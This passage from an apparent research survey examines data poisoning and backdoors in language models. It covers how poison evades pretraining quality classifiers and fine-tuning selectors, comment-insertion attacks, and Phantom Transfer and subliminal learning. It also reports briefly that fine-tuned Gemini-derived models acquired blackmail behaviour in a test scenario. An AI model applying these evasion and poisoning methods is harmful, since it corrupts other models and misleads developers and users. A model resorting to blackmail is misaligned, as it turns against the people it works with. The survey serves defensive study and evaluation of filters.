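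- The attacker first trains its own model with the same defence and settings, then prepares the poison on that model. This was the strongest attack they found.
- The attacker also runs the defence while preparing the poison. This copies the defender more faithfully, but the attack became weaker because the extra random changes made the poison too hard to optimize.

A designer who tested only the last version would have overrated the defence, even though the attacker used full knowledge of it. That knowledge helps only if the attacker can solve the resulting problem.

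Against the strongest version, gradient matching succeeded in none of 20 trials, down from a 90% success rate. Accuracy dropped from 92% to 88%, and training took about four hours instead of 16 minutes. The true success rate could still be about 10%, and a better adaptive attack may exist.

The paper also compares the method with filters. In the first test below, the attacker poisoned 1% of the data with the bullseye attack and the defender retrained only the last layer. In the second, the attacker added a small patch, either a noisy checkerboard or a logo, to 5% of the training images as a backdoor trigger. There, the new method trains the model on patches copied from other images.

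| Defence | Bullseye success | Accuracy | Backdoor success, checkerboard / logo | Accuracy, checkerboard / logo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 92.0% | 70% / 80% | 91.8% / 91.7% |
| Deep k-NN | 75% | 91.9% | 73% / 77% | 91.3% / 91.0% |
| Activation clustering | 0% | 91.3% | 80% / 87% | 81.1% / 80.4% |
| Spectral signatures | 0% | 92.1% | 69% / 84% | 77.3% / 77.4% |
| New training method | 10% | 88.6% | 26% / 26% | 91.4% / 91.2% |

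Two filters stopped every bullseye attack but had almost no effect on the backdoors, and in the backdoor test they lowered the model's accuracy by 10 to 14 points. Geiping and colleagues call the bullseye test ideal for filters because the poison gathers around the target in feature space. They also gave the filters the exact number of poisons, which no real defender would know. Neither attack was designed to lower a filter's score. The bullseye results therefore show that these filters can find poison that gathers in one place, but not whether they can find it when the attacker spreads it out.

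### A protocol for similarity filters

No single paper here sets out a complete test for a similarity filter, but most of one follows from this work.

1. **State what the attacker knows, and fix the order of moves.** Carlini and colleagues require the first part. For a filter, the statement should cover the rule, the scoring model's weights, the reference and the training settings. The order is an inference from Radiya-Dixit and colleagues and from Geiping and colleagues: the designer fixes the filter, the attacker prepares the poison, and only then does the defender draw any random numbers and train. A study of a new attack can assume less knowledge, as Carnerero-Cano and colleagues do when they hide the defence from the attacker, because success with less information is a stronger result. Failure with less information is a weaker one, so the designer of a filter should assume more. For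 language models, even the attacker's goal needs care. *Position* (2025) argues that security problems are harder to define for these models because they have no single task to protect.

2. **Show that the attack works without the filter.** Carlini and colleagues recommend this check, and the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues shows why it has to use the same network, data and training settings as the main test.

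3. **Put the filter's score into the attack objective.** Koh and colleagues did this for linear models, and Geiping and colleagues note that an attacker can turn any measure of abnormality into something to minimize. With the score s(x; R) and threshold τ defined earlier, one way to write the objective is an inference from their work:

 minimize A(x₁, …, xₙ) + λ Σᵢ max(0, τ + m − s(xᵢ; R)).

Here A is the attack's usual objective, such as the mismatch between gradients, and m is a safety margin for small differences between the defender's scores and the attacker's. The second term vanishes once every poison passes, so the attack doesn't make the poisons look more normal than they need to. If the defender computes R or τ from the poisoned data, the attacker has to recompute them as the poison changes. The attacker should also prepare the poison on a model trained with filtered data, by analogy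 with the best attack on Geiping and colleagues' defence. Tramèr and colleagues warn that objectives with several terms are hard to optimize, so the test should include simpler attacks, such as one that moves each poison back into the accepted region after every step.

4. **Vary the budget until the attack succeeds.** Carlini and colleagues ask for a curve of success against budget that extends to 100%. A poisoner has at least two budgets, the number of poisoned examples and the permitted change to each. The test should report the number as well as the percentage, given what Schwarzschild and colleagues found about dataset size. If the attack still fails when most of a class is poison, the researcher should suspect the attack before praising the filter.

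5. **Compare with random removal.** Draganov and colleagues used this control. The comparison should remove the same number of examples from each class, as Yang and colleagues did when testing SCR, and then retrain. It is an inference that an adaptive test needs this even more than an ordinary one, since poison tuned to a particular training run may break when any data goes missing.

6. **Report the data discarded and the accuracy.** Carlini and colleagues ask for accuracy without an attack and for results across all thresholds. For a filter, that means plotting the share of poison removed against the share of clean data removed, including on a dataset with no poison. Schwarzschild and colleagues' 100 trials are a reasonable minimum where the cost allows it. Results should also appear target by target, counting the best attack on each one, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*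 recommends for images.

7. **Leak the reference, then contaminate it.** Both tests are inferences. In the first, the attacker receives the exact reference examples. If the filter then fails, its protection depended on a secret, and the designer has to show that the secret meets Carlini and colleagues' two conditions. A random sample is easy to replace only if the defender has more clean data to draw from. It may also be possible to work out, for example if the developer publishes the filtered dataset and so reveals which examples passed. This test would help settle how much SAGE gains from hiding its verified images. In the second test, the researcher slips poison into the reference, starting with one example and adding more until the filter fails. The result would show how many mistakes the filter can tolerate, which Zeng and colleagues' tests left open.

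## Do the quality filters on pretraining data keep poison out?

Language model developers discard much of the web text they collect, and many use a quality classifier to decide what to keep. They choose these classifiers to improve the model's performance, not to resist attackers. Recent tests suggest that poison passes the filters at roughly the same rate as clean text of the same kind, even when nobody has optimized it to pass.

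### How developers choose web text

Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, proposed DSIR, a method that selects raw text to match a target such as Wikipedia and books. It counts the words and pairs of adjacent words in each document and sorts them into 10,000 buckets. It then compares how often each bucket occurs in the target and in the raw data. The weight of a document is

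w = Πⱼ (pⱼ / qⱼ)^zⱼ,

where zⱼ is the document's count for bucket j, and pⱼ and qⱼ are the bucket's frequencies in the target and in the raw data. DSIR draws documents at random with probabilities proportional to their weights, so that the selected text as a whole resembles the target.

Because the weight is a product, ordinary text can make up for a suspicious passage. If a word is twice as common in the target as in the raw data, each use of it doubles the weight. Ten such words multiply the weight by 1,024, which would offset a poisoned passage that divided it by 1,000. Xie and colleagues judged DSIR by accuracy on language tasks, where it beat random selection by 2% to 2.5%, and did not test it against attacks.

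Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, used a classifier instead to build a corpus. The corpus and its filter are usually called DCLM. They trained the classifier on about 400,000 documents, half of them random web pages. The other half came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers, and from popular posts in a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. After earlier steps remove spam and duplicates, the filter keeps the highest-scoring 10% of pages. According to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), the whole process leaves 2.1% of the original text.

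Li and colleagues chose the reference purely by how well it worked. They trained a model of about seven billion parameters on the text selected with each candidate, then tested it on 22 tasks. The model scored 41.0 when the reference was the instructions and forum posts and 35.7 when it was Wikipedia, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. They also found that human judgments of quality were of limited use for choosing data.

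The FineWeb-Edu filter, described in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), favors web pages that resemble those a large language model rated highly for educational value, rather than pages that resemble a curated collection. Its designers had the model rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5, then trained a small classifier to predict those ratings, because running the large model on the whole web would cost too much. The usual cut-off is 3.

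Attackers can download both classifiers and score their drafts privately. The DCLM classifier is especially useful to them because other developers have adopted it. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes a dataset built partly with it, and *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls it widely used. A developer can train a private classifier instead, but usually for reasons other than keeping attackers from testing against it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, evaluates a new classifier by how efficiently models train on the text it selects, and reports a 1.35-fold improvement over DCLM's.

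Some developers also use the score to decide how often to repeat each document in training. Within each topic, the pipeline in *Olmo 3* (2025) drops the lowest-scoring 40% of the text and repeats the best up to seven times. A poisoned document with a high enough score could therefore appear several times. If a repeat were as effective as a new document, an attacker would need as few as 36 documents to get the 250 exposures that Souly and colleagues found sufficient for a backdoor. Their experiments used separate documents, so the effect of repeating a few is uncertain.

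### References that strangers can edit

Anyone can edit most of Wikipedia, and anyone with a Reddit account can post and vote in the forum that DCLM uses. An attacker could try to get text into the reference before a developer next collects it. A few posts among roughly 200,000 positive examples would hardly change how the classifier treats common words. A rare word is more vulnerable, because a few posts might account for most of its appearances. The classifier could then learn to treat that word as a sign of quality, and the attacker could add it to poisoned pages to raise their scores. Li and colleagues did not test this.

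Developers also often add Wikipedia directly to the training data as a separate source, so a malicious edit may never go through the quality classifier.

### What earns a high score

A quality classifier can score a document higher even though it is less typical of the reference data, as long as it is less typical of the raw web by a larger factor. Suppose document A is equally likely under both, so its score is 0.5. Document B is 4 times less likely than A under the reference but 40 times less likely under the web. B is therefore 10 times more likely under the reference than under the web, and its score is 0.91.

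Nait Saada and colleagues found that this has a large effect in practice. They sorted the documents in one reference set into ten groups by classifier score, then trained models on web text filtered with increasing strictness. As the filter became stricter, the models got steadily better at predicting the highest-scoring group and much worse at predicting the lowest. In effect, the filter had discarded the part of its own reference set that resembled ordinary web pages.

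This helps performance. In another experiment, Nait Saada and colleagues used a small reference set to select a large one from the web, then used the large one to filter the web again. A model trained on the second selection answered 53.8% of test questions correctly, compared with 50.1% for a model trained on the large reference set. They conclude that quality filtering helps mainly by removing bad data, and that the "quality" these classifiers measure is close to similarity of style or subject.

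Poison therefore mainly has to avoid looking like the noise that fills the raw web, and it does not have to imitate the reference well. The filter may remove gibberish but keep fluent text that makes a false claim.

### Rewriting documents in the style of Wikipedia

A change of style alone can raise a document's score. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, took 100,000 random web documents and had a language model rewrite them in the style of Wikipedia while preserving the information. They scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two similar ones from Nvidia:

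| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Rewritten documents admitted at a cut-off of 3 after originally scoring 2 or lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

Average scores from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose in all 26 subject areas the researchers examined. At a stricter cut-off of 4, the classifier still admitted about 1% of the rewritten documents.

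The classifiers still rejected most of the rewritten documents, but the rewriting model had no access to the scores and rewrote each document only once. An attacker could write many drafts, score them privately and publish only those that pass. At a 6% success rate, that would take about 17 drafts for each accepted document.

The higher scores may be right, since a clearer page may be more educational. To check, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked students to rate 100 documents using the same instructions the large language model had received. The students' ratings were 0.77 points lower on average, which suggests that the classifier learned from inflated ratings. However, the researchers had picked documents whose scores changed a lot after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for typical pages. They also tested only Wikipedia's style, so other tidy rewriting might raise scores as much.

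### Poison that is already on the web

Some opponents of generative AI run services that feed bad text to the crawlers that collect training data. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested the output of one service, Poison Fountain, which generates text and code with deliberate errors. Three researchers checked 322 samples by hand and found a false statement, broken logic or a misused programming interface in 68% of them.

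The DCLM classifier rated 42.6% of the service's text above its cut-off, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from an unfiltered crawl. The FineWeb-Edu classifier gave the service's text an average score of 1.21, slightly higher than the 1.14 it gave real pages that had already passed FineWeb's basic filters. Most of the poisoned text reads like technical documentation, which may explain the high scores.

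Yet almost none of it survived the full DCLM pipeline. The table shows what share of each kind of text remained after each of three public pipelines. The FineWeb pipeline here does not include the educational classifier, and C4 is an older corpus filtered with simple rules.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Unfiltered web pages, all languages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
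| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

Only 0.1% of the poison survived DCLM, but DCLM also removed 99.8% of real web pages and real documentation, so the low survival rate is little evidence that it can tell poison from clean text. Most of the poison that the pipelines removed failed a rule requiring most words to contain a letter, and real documentation failed that rule even more often.

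The comparison with unfiltered pages can mislead, because only 28.1% of them are in English and the pipelines are built for English. If all the surviving pages were English, about 31% of English pages would have passed FineWeb and 54% C4. By that estimate, FineWeb removed a larger share of the poison than of ordinary English text, while C4 did not.

Code was even harder to filter. A public pipeline for cleaning source code kept 93.6% of the service's code and 95.0% of real code. Among the samples that people had checked, filtering reduced the defective share from 66.5% to 65.2%. This test assumes that the code would reach a public repository, since the pipeline collects from repositories and not from web pages.

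Zhang and colleagues also tested poison from three published attacks, including backdoors in code completion and in a chat model. They compared each poisoned document with its clean original. Their survival rates never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and in some cases the poison survived more often.

Some of this material has already reached public collections. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three sites publicly identified as serving bad text. Only 14 came from Poison Fountain. The researchers also found one page of machine-generated nonsense in the released FineWeb dataset, after searching more than 443 million documents. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not train a model on the material. Random errors on many subjects are also less likely to plant a particular behaviour than 250 documents that all teach it.

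### Following a comment through the filters

An attacker who owns no website can still post comments on other people's. Graf and colleagues arrived at their inclusion rate of 0.13% by replacing existing comments on copies of web pages and running those pages through the filters used for Olmo 3. The inserted text averaged 37.5 words. Each row below shows the share that continues from the stage before it:

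| Stage | Share that continues | Share of all pages remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes the English filters | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 0.13% |

Of the last three stages, the quality classifier removes the smallest share of what reaches it, only about half. To get 250 documents included, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, compared with 88,000 without the classifier, so it makes the attack harder but does not prevent it.

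Pages with their original comments passed the last three stages 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with inserted comments. Graf and colleagues did not consider the difference significant. The filters score a whole page, so a short comment on a long article has little effect on the result, and an attacker's comment can pass because the rest of the page is well written.

The figure of 190,000 is a rough estimate. In a larger count, only 23% of pages with comments accepted them from people without an account, and an attacker limited to those pages would need more than 800,000 attempts. But an attacker who can tell in advance which pages have comments can skip the rest, and only about 6,000 of the 190,000 pages have them.

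A bigger uncertainty is whether 250 comments would be enough. Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total. A comment of 37.5 words has perhaps 50 tokens, so 250 comments would contain about 12,500. If the total amount of poisoned text matters more than the number of documents, the attacker would need about 8,400 comments in the final dataset, or more than six million attempts. The attack failed with 100 documents, and the evidence that 250 are enough is fairly narrow, since the backdoor only made the model produce gibberish.

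The main estimate also assumes that the attacker does not optimize against the classifier. In a separate test, Graf and colleagues had a language model reword its comments over several rounds, using feedback on which ones survived, but survival did not rise significantly. This is some evidence that wording matters little when a comment is a small part of a page. It is weaker evidence about attackers who control the whole page or choose pages that already score well. Graf and colleagues note that attackers could choose their sites strategically, especially when a developer publishes its data sources and filtering tools.

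### What remains after training

Poison that reaches the dataset may still have little effect on the finished model. Graf and colleagues tested this by training models on web text with added examples that favoured one company over a competitor. They then measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a statement that favoured the attacker's choice than to the same statement with the names swapped. A model with no preference would score 50%. The table shows results before and after instruction tuning, in which the models learned from clean examples of chat and safe behaviour:

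| Model size (parameters) | Before tuning: no poison | 0.001% poison | 0.1% poison | After tuning: no poison | 0.001% poison | 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 55.3% | 58.3% | 73.9% | 56.5% | 58.2% | 63.9% |
| 260 million | 53.3% | 59.8% | 73.0% | 54.8% | 59.0% | 59.7% |
| 1.3 billion | 52.5% | 63.7% | 71.5% | 51.3% | 53.6% | 54.0% |

Before tuning, the smallest dose had a greater effect on larger models. After tuning, the largest dose shifted the 1.3-billion-parameter model by only 2.7 percentage points, down from 19, while the smallest model kept about 40% of its original shift. Poison written as ordinary prose, without question-and-answer labels, no longer affected the largest model.

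Even the smallest dose, 0.001% of the training data, was much more than 250 comments. The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so its smallest dose was 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments. The experiment therefore does not show that 250 comments can change how favorably a model describes a company.

Instruction tuning may be less effective against backdoors. Training on ordinary conversations can weaken the preference for a company because that preference affects answers to ordinary questions, but the tuning data may never contain a backdoor's trigger. The backdoor in Hu and colleagues' study still worked after further training had turned the models into agents. More pretraining on clean text can weaken a backdoor, but in Souly and colleagues' experiments the backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier data.

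Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training, which also changes any poison in the text. Graf and colleagues inserted four kinds of poison into web pages and had a model paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Poison that relied on random characters survived in 1.2% of documents, and poison that relied on exact repetition in 1.0%. A trigger for unsafe answers survived in 6.7%, but the unsafe content remained in 70.0%. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%.

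Rewriting is therefore a useful defence when the attack depends on exact wording, but much less so when the harm is in the meaning. Rewriting text before filtering it might also raise the scores of poisoned pages that a quality classifier would otherwise have rejected. Developers have usually filtered first, according to Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz.

### Checking where text came from

A developer can also defend the dataset without judging what the text looks like. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* recommends cryptographic hashes for datasets that are lists of web addresses. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file changes the code. The dataset's maintainer publishes a hash for each item, and users discard any download that does not match. This prevents an attacker from poisoning the dataset by buying an expired domain and replacing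 the files on it. In 2023, this attack could have poisoned 0.01% of two large image datasets for $60. Six of the ten datasets in the study adopted the recommended checks.

Hash checks also reject files with harmless changes, such as resized images, so users lose some good data. More importantly, a matching hash proves only that the file hasn't changed since the maintainer collected it. If the page already contained a poisoned comment by then, the hash will still match.

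An attacker who knows exactly when a Wikipedia article will be copied for a snapshot can make a malicious edit just beforehand and be nearly certain that the snapshot includes it. The same paper suggests copying articles in random order, or waiting before including new edits so that moderators can reverse the bad ones. Moderators undo vandalism within a few minutes on average. If a malicious edit lasts five minutes and the snapshot could happen at any time in a 24-hour period, the snapshot has about a 0.3% chance of including the edit.

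Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before filtering, or scoring them separately from the rest of the page, which would keep a good article from helping a comment pass the filter. Developers could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and compare copies of a page from different dates to find newly added text. However, these measures could exclude or reduce the weight of valuable user-written text, such as the popular forum answers in DCLM's reference.

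None of these measures helps much when a site's owner serves the poison. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers watch online communities, where people often announce such sites, and exclude the addresses. This would have caught all three sites from which Common Crawl stored the 564 documents. But 4,353 (88.5%) of all the documents of this kind that the researchers found in Common Crawl came from two other sites that nobody in the communities had mentioned.

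Developers could check facts and run code to catch what a list of addresses misses, but those checks are hard to automate. When Zhang and colleagues asked six language models to find the errors in Poison Fountain's output, their agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The human annotators agreed with one another at 0.92 on a similar scale.

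## Do filters protect fine-tuning data?

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining corpora. Dolly and Alpaca, two widely used collections of instructions and answers, have about 15,000 and 52,000 examples. Developers can have a language model judge every example, which should make filtering more effective. But each poisoned example is also a larger share of the data, and strict selection can increase that share if the example is kept.

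### What quality selection removes

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests even when nobody intends it to. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes earlier work that traced much of this effect to a small part of ordinary instruction data. A model fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful examples complied with over 70% of harmful requests, compared with 13% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples.

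Li and colleagues (not the group behind DCLM) tested whether quality selection stops an attacker from causing this damage on purpose. They removed harmful examples from Dolly and mixed 1,900 of the remaining examples with 100 poisoned ones. They scored all 2,000 with DataMan, a small language model that rates text quality, and dropped the lowest-scoring 10% to 90%. They then fine-tuned three models on the rest and had GPT-4o-mini rate each model's responses to 330 harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful.

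Selection worked well against openly harmful examples, whose answers comply with harmful requests. DataMan kept 30% of them when the researchers dropped 10% of the data, 6% when they dropped 30%, and none when they dropped 90%. Selection was less effective against harmless-looking examples chosen for their damaging effect. Between 58% and 88% of these survived when the researchers dropped half the data, but no more than 39% survived the strictest setting.

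### Poison written for the selector

Li and colleagues then built an attack that accounts for the selector. A language model repeatedly rewrites an example, and the attacker scores each version by how closely its gradient matches the average gradient of openly harmful examples and by DataMan's rating. The attacker first optimizes only for the harmful effect, then adds a penalty for versions that DataMan rates below a threshold. The finished examples mostly look harmless. LlamaGuard, a moderation tool, flagged seven of the 100 made from harmful originals, compared with 87 of 100 openly harmful examples.

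The table shows the average harm score without filtering and after dropping 90% of the data. Before any fine-tuning, the three models scored 1.13, 1.28 and 1.69.

| Data added to the clean examples | Poison kept at 90% filtering | Llama 2 7B, no filter / 90% | Llama 3 8B, no filter / 90% | Qwen2 7B, no filter / 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.25 / 1.65 | 2.74 / 1.73 | 2.20 / 1.69 |
| Openly harmful examples | 0% | 4.42 / 1.87 | 4.64 / 1.69 | 4.36 / 1.69 |
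| Optimized poison from harmful originals | 91–92% | 2.55 / 3.30 | 3.94 / 4.01 | 3.42 / 3.43 |
| Optimized poison from harmless originals | 83–85% | 2.23 / 2.20 | 3.05 / 2.36 | 2.27 / 1.63 |

Strict filtering made the openly harmful examples almost useless to the attacker, but the poison optimized from harmful originals became more damaging relative to clean data. On Llama 2, that poison raised the score 0.3 points above the clean-data score without a filter and 1.65 points above it with one.

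Small gaps in the table mean little, because Llama 2 scored 0.22 points above the clean result even after the filter had removed every openly harmful example. The evidence that poison made from harmless originals still works after strict filtering is therefore weak. It raised the score by about 0.6 points on two models and not at all on the third.

The average score also depends on the judge, ranging from 3.17 to 3.58 when five judge models scored the same responses. Scores for individual responses varied much more, which suggests that the fine-tuned models complied fully with some harmful requests but still refused others.

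### How filtering concentrates poison

The 100 poisons began as 5% of 2,000 examples. Dropping 90% of the data leaves 200 examples, and if 91 of them are poisons, poison makes up about 45% of what the model learns from. In general,

share after filtering = p × r / k,

where p is the poison's original share, r is its retention rate and k is the fraction of all data that the filter keeps. Here that is 0.05 × 0.91 / 0.10 = 0.455. Random removal would keep about 10 poisons among the 200, leaving their share at 5%.

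The filter removed nine poisons and 1,791 clean examples, so the attack became more effective mainly because less clean data remained to counteract it. Li and colleagues also varied the amount of clean data from 900 to 2,900 examples and found that more clean data reduced the harm, although the benefit levelled off.

Milder filtering looks like a better tradeoff in this experiment. Dropping 30% of the data removed 94% of the openly harmful examples and raised the optimized poison's share only from 5% to about 7%. The poison then added 0.55 to 1.2 points to the clean score, depending on the model, compared with 1.65 to 2.3 points at the strictest setting.

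The attacker's original share of 5% is large. Since r cannot exceed 1, a filter that keeps a tenth of the data can raise the attacker's share at most tenfold, so an attacker with 0.1% of a dataset could reach at most 1%. The experiments did not test shares that low.

### Did the attacker need to target the filter?

The quality stage, the part of the attack aimed at the selector, added little. When Li and colleagues left it out, 88% of the poisons still received one of DataMan's top two ratings. After 90% filtering, Llama 2's harm score was 3.21, compared with 3.30 for the full attack. Rewriting by a language model already produced text that the selector rated highly, much as rewriting web pages in the style of Wikipedia raised their scores.

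Removing the first stage, which optimizes only for the harmful effect, made a bigger difference, lowering the score to 2.64. That is still about a point above the clean result, but this version of the attack still searched for harmful gradients because the quality stage also rewards them.

An attacker also doesn't need the exact selector. Poison optimized against DataMan survived two other quality selectors, QuRater and DEITA, at much higher rates than older kinds of poison, and still weakened refusals. The attacker doesn't need the exact model either. After 90% filtering, poison prepared on the smallest Llama 2 produced scores of 4.05 on Llama 3, 2.85 on Qwen2, and 3.92 and 2.93 on the two larger versions of Llama 2. The study included only models from 2023 and 2024.

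A theorem in the same paper explains why no quality threshold can solve the problem. Suppose an attacker can turn clean examples into poison while changing each quality score by at most δ. Any poison whose original scored at least τ + δ will pass a threshold of τ. For example, if 30% of clean examples score above 4.5 and rewriting changes scores by at most 0.5, at least 30% of the poison passes a threshold of 4. Raising the threshold removes more poison but also more clean data. The theorem assumes that such rewriting can preserve the harmful effect, which only the experiments can show.

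### Selecting for safety as well as quality

Li and colleagues recommend that data selection put more weight on safety. Several methods already do this. One of them, *DataShield* (2026), estimates a direction in a model's internal representations that separates complying with a request from refusing it, then scores each fine-tuning example by how far it shifts the model along that direction. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples left models safer than the original instruction-tuned versions. That result is for ordinary data, not poison written to score low.

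Gradient filters offer some hope here, because they resist an attack best when its goal opposes the reference, and a safety reference can directly cover the refusals that this attacker wants to weaken. But real attacks may not be exactly opposed to the reference, and it cannot cover every kind of harmful request. Running the optimized attack with a safety score in place of DataMan's would show how much an attacker could still achieve.

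### A preference hidden in harmless answers

The Phantom Transfer attack by Draganov and colleagues has a milder goal. It makes a model favour a particular country, person or religion by training it on harmless-looking answers from a model that already has that preference. The tests used filters meant to be stronger than a real defender's. One compared word frequencies in the poisoned dataset with those in a clean version, made with the same prompts and the same request for short answers but without the preference. Another was a language model told which entity was favoured and how the attack worked.

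The word comparison flagged 4.3% to 5.4% of the poisoned answers, and the informed judge flagged 1.4% to 5.8%. Spectral and clustering filters also left the attack largely intact. Simpler versions of the word comparison and the judge, with less information about the attack, caught every example of a conventional backdoor with a visible trigger.

A classifier trained on known poison for the same four entities did somewhat better. Filtering with it eliminated GPT-4.1 Mini's preference for Stalin, but the model still named the other entities as its favourites in 34% to 56% of answers.

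The researchers also had another model rewrite every answer. The table shows how often the fine-tuned models named the favoured entity, and includes random removal of 10% of the data for comparison. Models trained on the clean twin almost never named it.

| Favoured entity | GPT-4.1, random removal | GPT-4.1, answers rewritten | GPT-4.1 Mini, random removal | GPT-4.1 Mini, informed judge | GPT-4.1 Mini, answers rewritten |
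|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 44% | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 60% | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| Stalin | 33% | 8% | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 44% | 36% | 32% | 52% |

Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal. That fairly describes the judge's effect on most entities, but rewriting more than halved the rate in four of the eight comparisons. A clear preference still remained in most cases after rewriting, and the rate for the United Kingdom rose in the smaller model. Each figure is based on only about 50 questions, so differences of a few points could be chance.

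The informed judge's detection rate is low partly because of how the researchers built the dataset. The attacker had already run the same judge model, GPT-5.1-mini, three times on every answer and discarded any it flagged, so another pass was bound to find little. This strategy is realistic for an attacker who can guess the filter, but the result does not show that a different judge would do as badly.

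Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, tried a different filter. They found that about one in 200 answers in the Catholicism dataset contained a word loosely connected with religion. In a sample, Gemini 3.5 Flash rejected about half of those answers and 2% of the others. They then generated a new dataset in the same way, with Gemini as the filter. Models trained on it named Catholicism about half as often in one setting, with a larger reduction in another. The comparison used a single training run per setting, but it suggests that a better filter can remove a substantial part of the effect.

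### What the attack requires

The main Phantom Transfer experiments used only poisoned examples. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean data, success depended on the proportion of poisoned examples rather than their number. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean answers worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. This differs from the backdoor that needed about 250 documents regardless of dataset size. A likely reason is that every clean answer counteracts a general preference but not a backdoor.

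The type of question matters too. Fine-tuning on 5,000 answers to open-ended requests, such as one for a story, led the model to name Catholicism more than half the time, compared with less than 20% of the time for 5,000 answers to more restricted questions. Open-ended requests give the poisoned model more choices that can reflect its preference.

The defender's training method can also change the result. Many developers use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which lets fine-tuning change the model's parameters in only a small number of directions. In tests by Feng and colleagues, the Catholicism data made a small model name the religion 53% of the time with a very restrictive LoRA setting, and 14% of the time when all parameters could change. A test with one training method may therefore understate or overstate the danger for a developer who uses another.

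The attack also needs data where short answers are acceptable, and the researchers did not formally test whether human reviewers could spot the poison. A preference for a country is much simpler than most harmful behaviours, but the same approach did produce a backdoor. After training on a dataset that was half poison, models favoured Catholicism more often when a question mentioned Reagan, and this effect survived both the informed judge and rewriting. The backdoor worked much less well with Catholicism as the trigger and Reagan as the favourite.

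### Where does the signal sit?

Phantom Transfer builds on subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. In their main experiment, a "teacher" model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. A "student" that started as the same model and trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, although the numbers contained nothing about owls that a filter based on meaning could detect.

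Researchers disagree about how this works. One explanation is that the model internally links certain words and numbers, so raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of particular numbers. But Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the effect persists when students train only on numbers without such links. Another study found the signal at the few positions where teachers with different preferences would have continued the sequence differently.

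Blank and colleagues propose that the teacher's instruction acts like a fixed vector added to the model's activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. Their experiments support this in both models. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all of the effect, and undoing the change along the corresponding direction in the student removed more than half of it. Models represent concepts differently, so a vector that represents "owls" in one may represent nothing in another. This would explain why number sequences seldom transfer a preference between model families.

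*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes subliminal learning to the fine-tuning method, but Feng and colleagues dispute this. After training on 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, the student chose cats as its favourite 87% of the time with the most restrictive form of LoRA and 3% with full fine-tuning. But with 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Feng and colleagues think limits on training favour simple changes to the model, and that a general liking for cats is a simpler change than memorizing thousands of sequences.

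None of these accounts fits Phantom Transfer well, because the attack transfers easily between model families. A preference planted in answers from Google's Gemma 3 carried over to GPT-4.1, and in later tests to Llama and Qwen models. When Draganov and colleagues tried to reproduce the attack with a fixed vector, they got mostly weak results, even though the answers expressed the preference openly. They suggest instead that all language models learn shared associations between wording and subjects, and that faint traces of these associations remain in the answers.

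A signal specific to one model may be undetectable to any judge that reads the text, but the attacker has to know which model the defender will train. Faint traces of meaning work on many models, but a careful enough judge could in principle find them. The test with Gemini supports this second explanation for at least part of Phantom Transfer.

### Replacing answers instead of deleting them

Filters can fail to remove a trait even without an attacker. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* examined three traits of its Gemini models: expressing negative emotion when a user keeps telling them they are wrong, doubting that the year is 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. (SFT is supervised fine-tuning, which means training on example answers.) The negative emotion depended little on which model wrote the training answers. But a model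 trained on Gemini's answers to 10,000 prompts acquired both the doubt about the date and the tendency to blackmail. Dropping the roughly 5% to 10% of prompts most closely connected to each of these two traits had almost no effect. Keeping those prompts but replacing the answers with ones from other models largely removed the trait.

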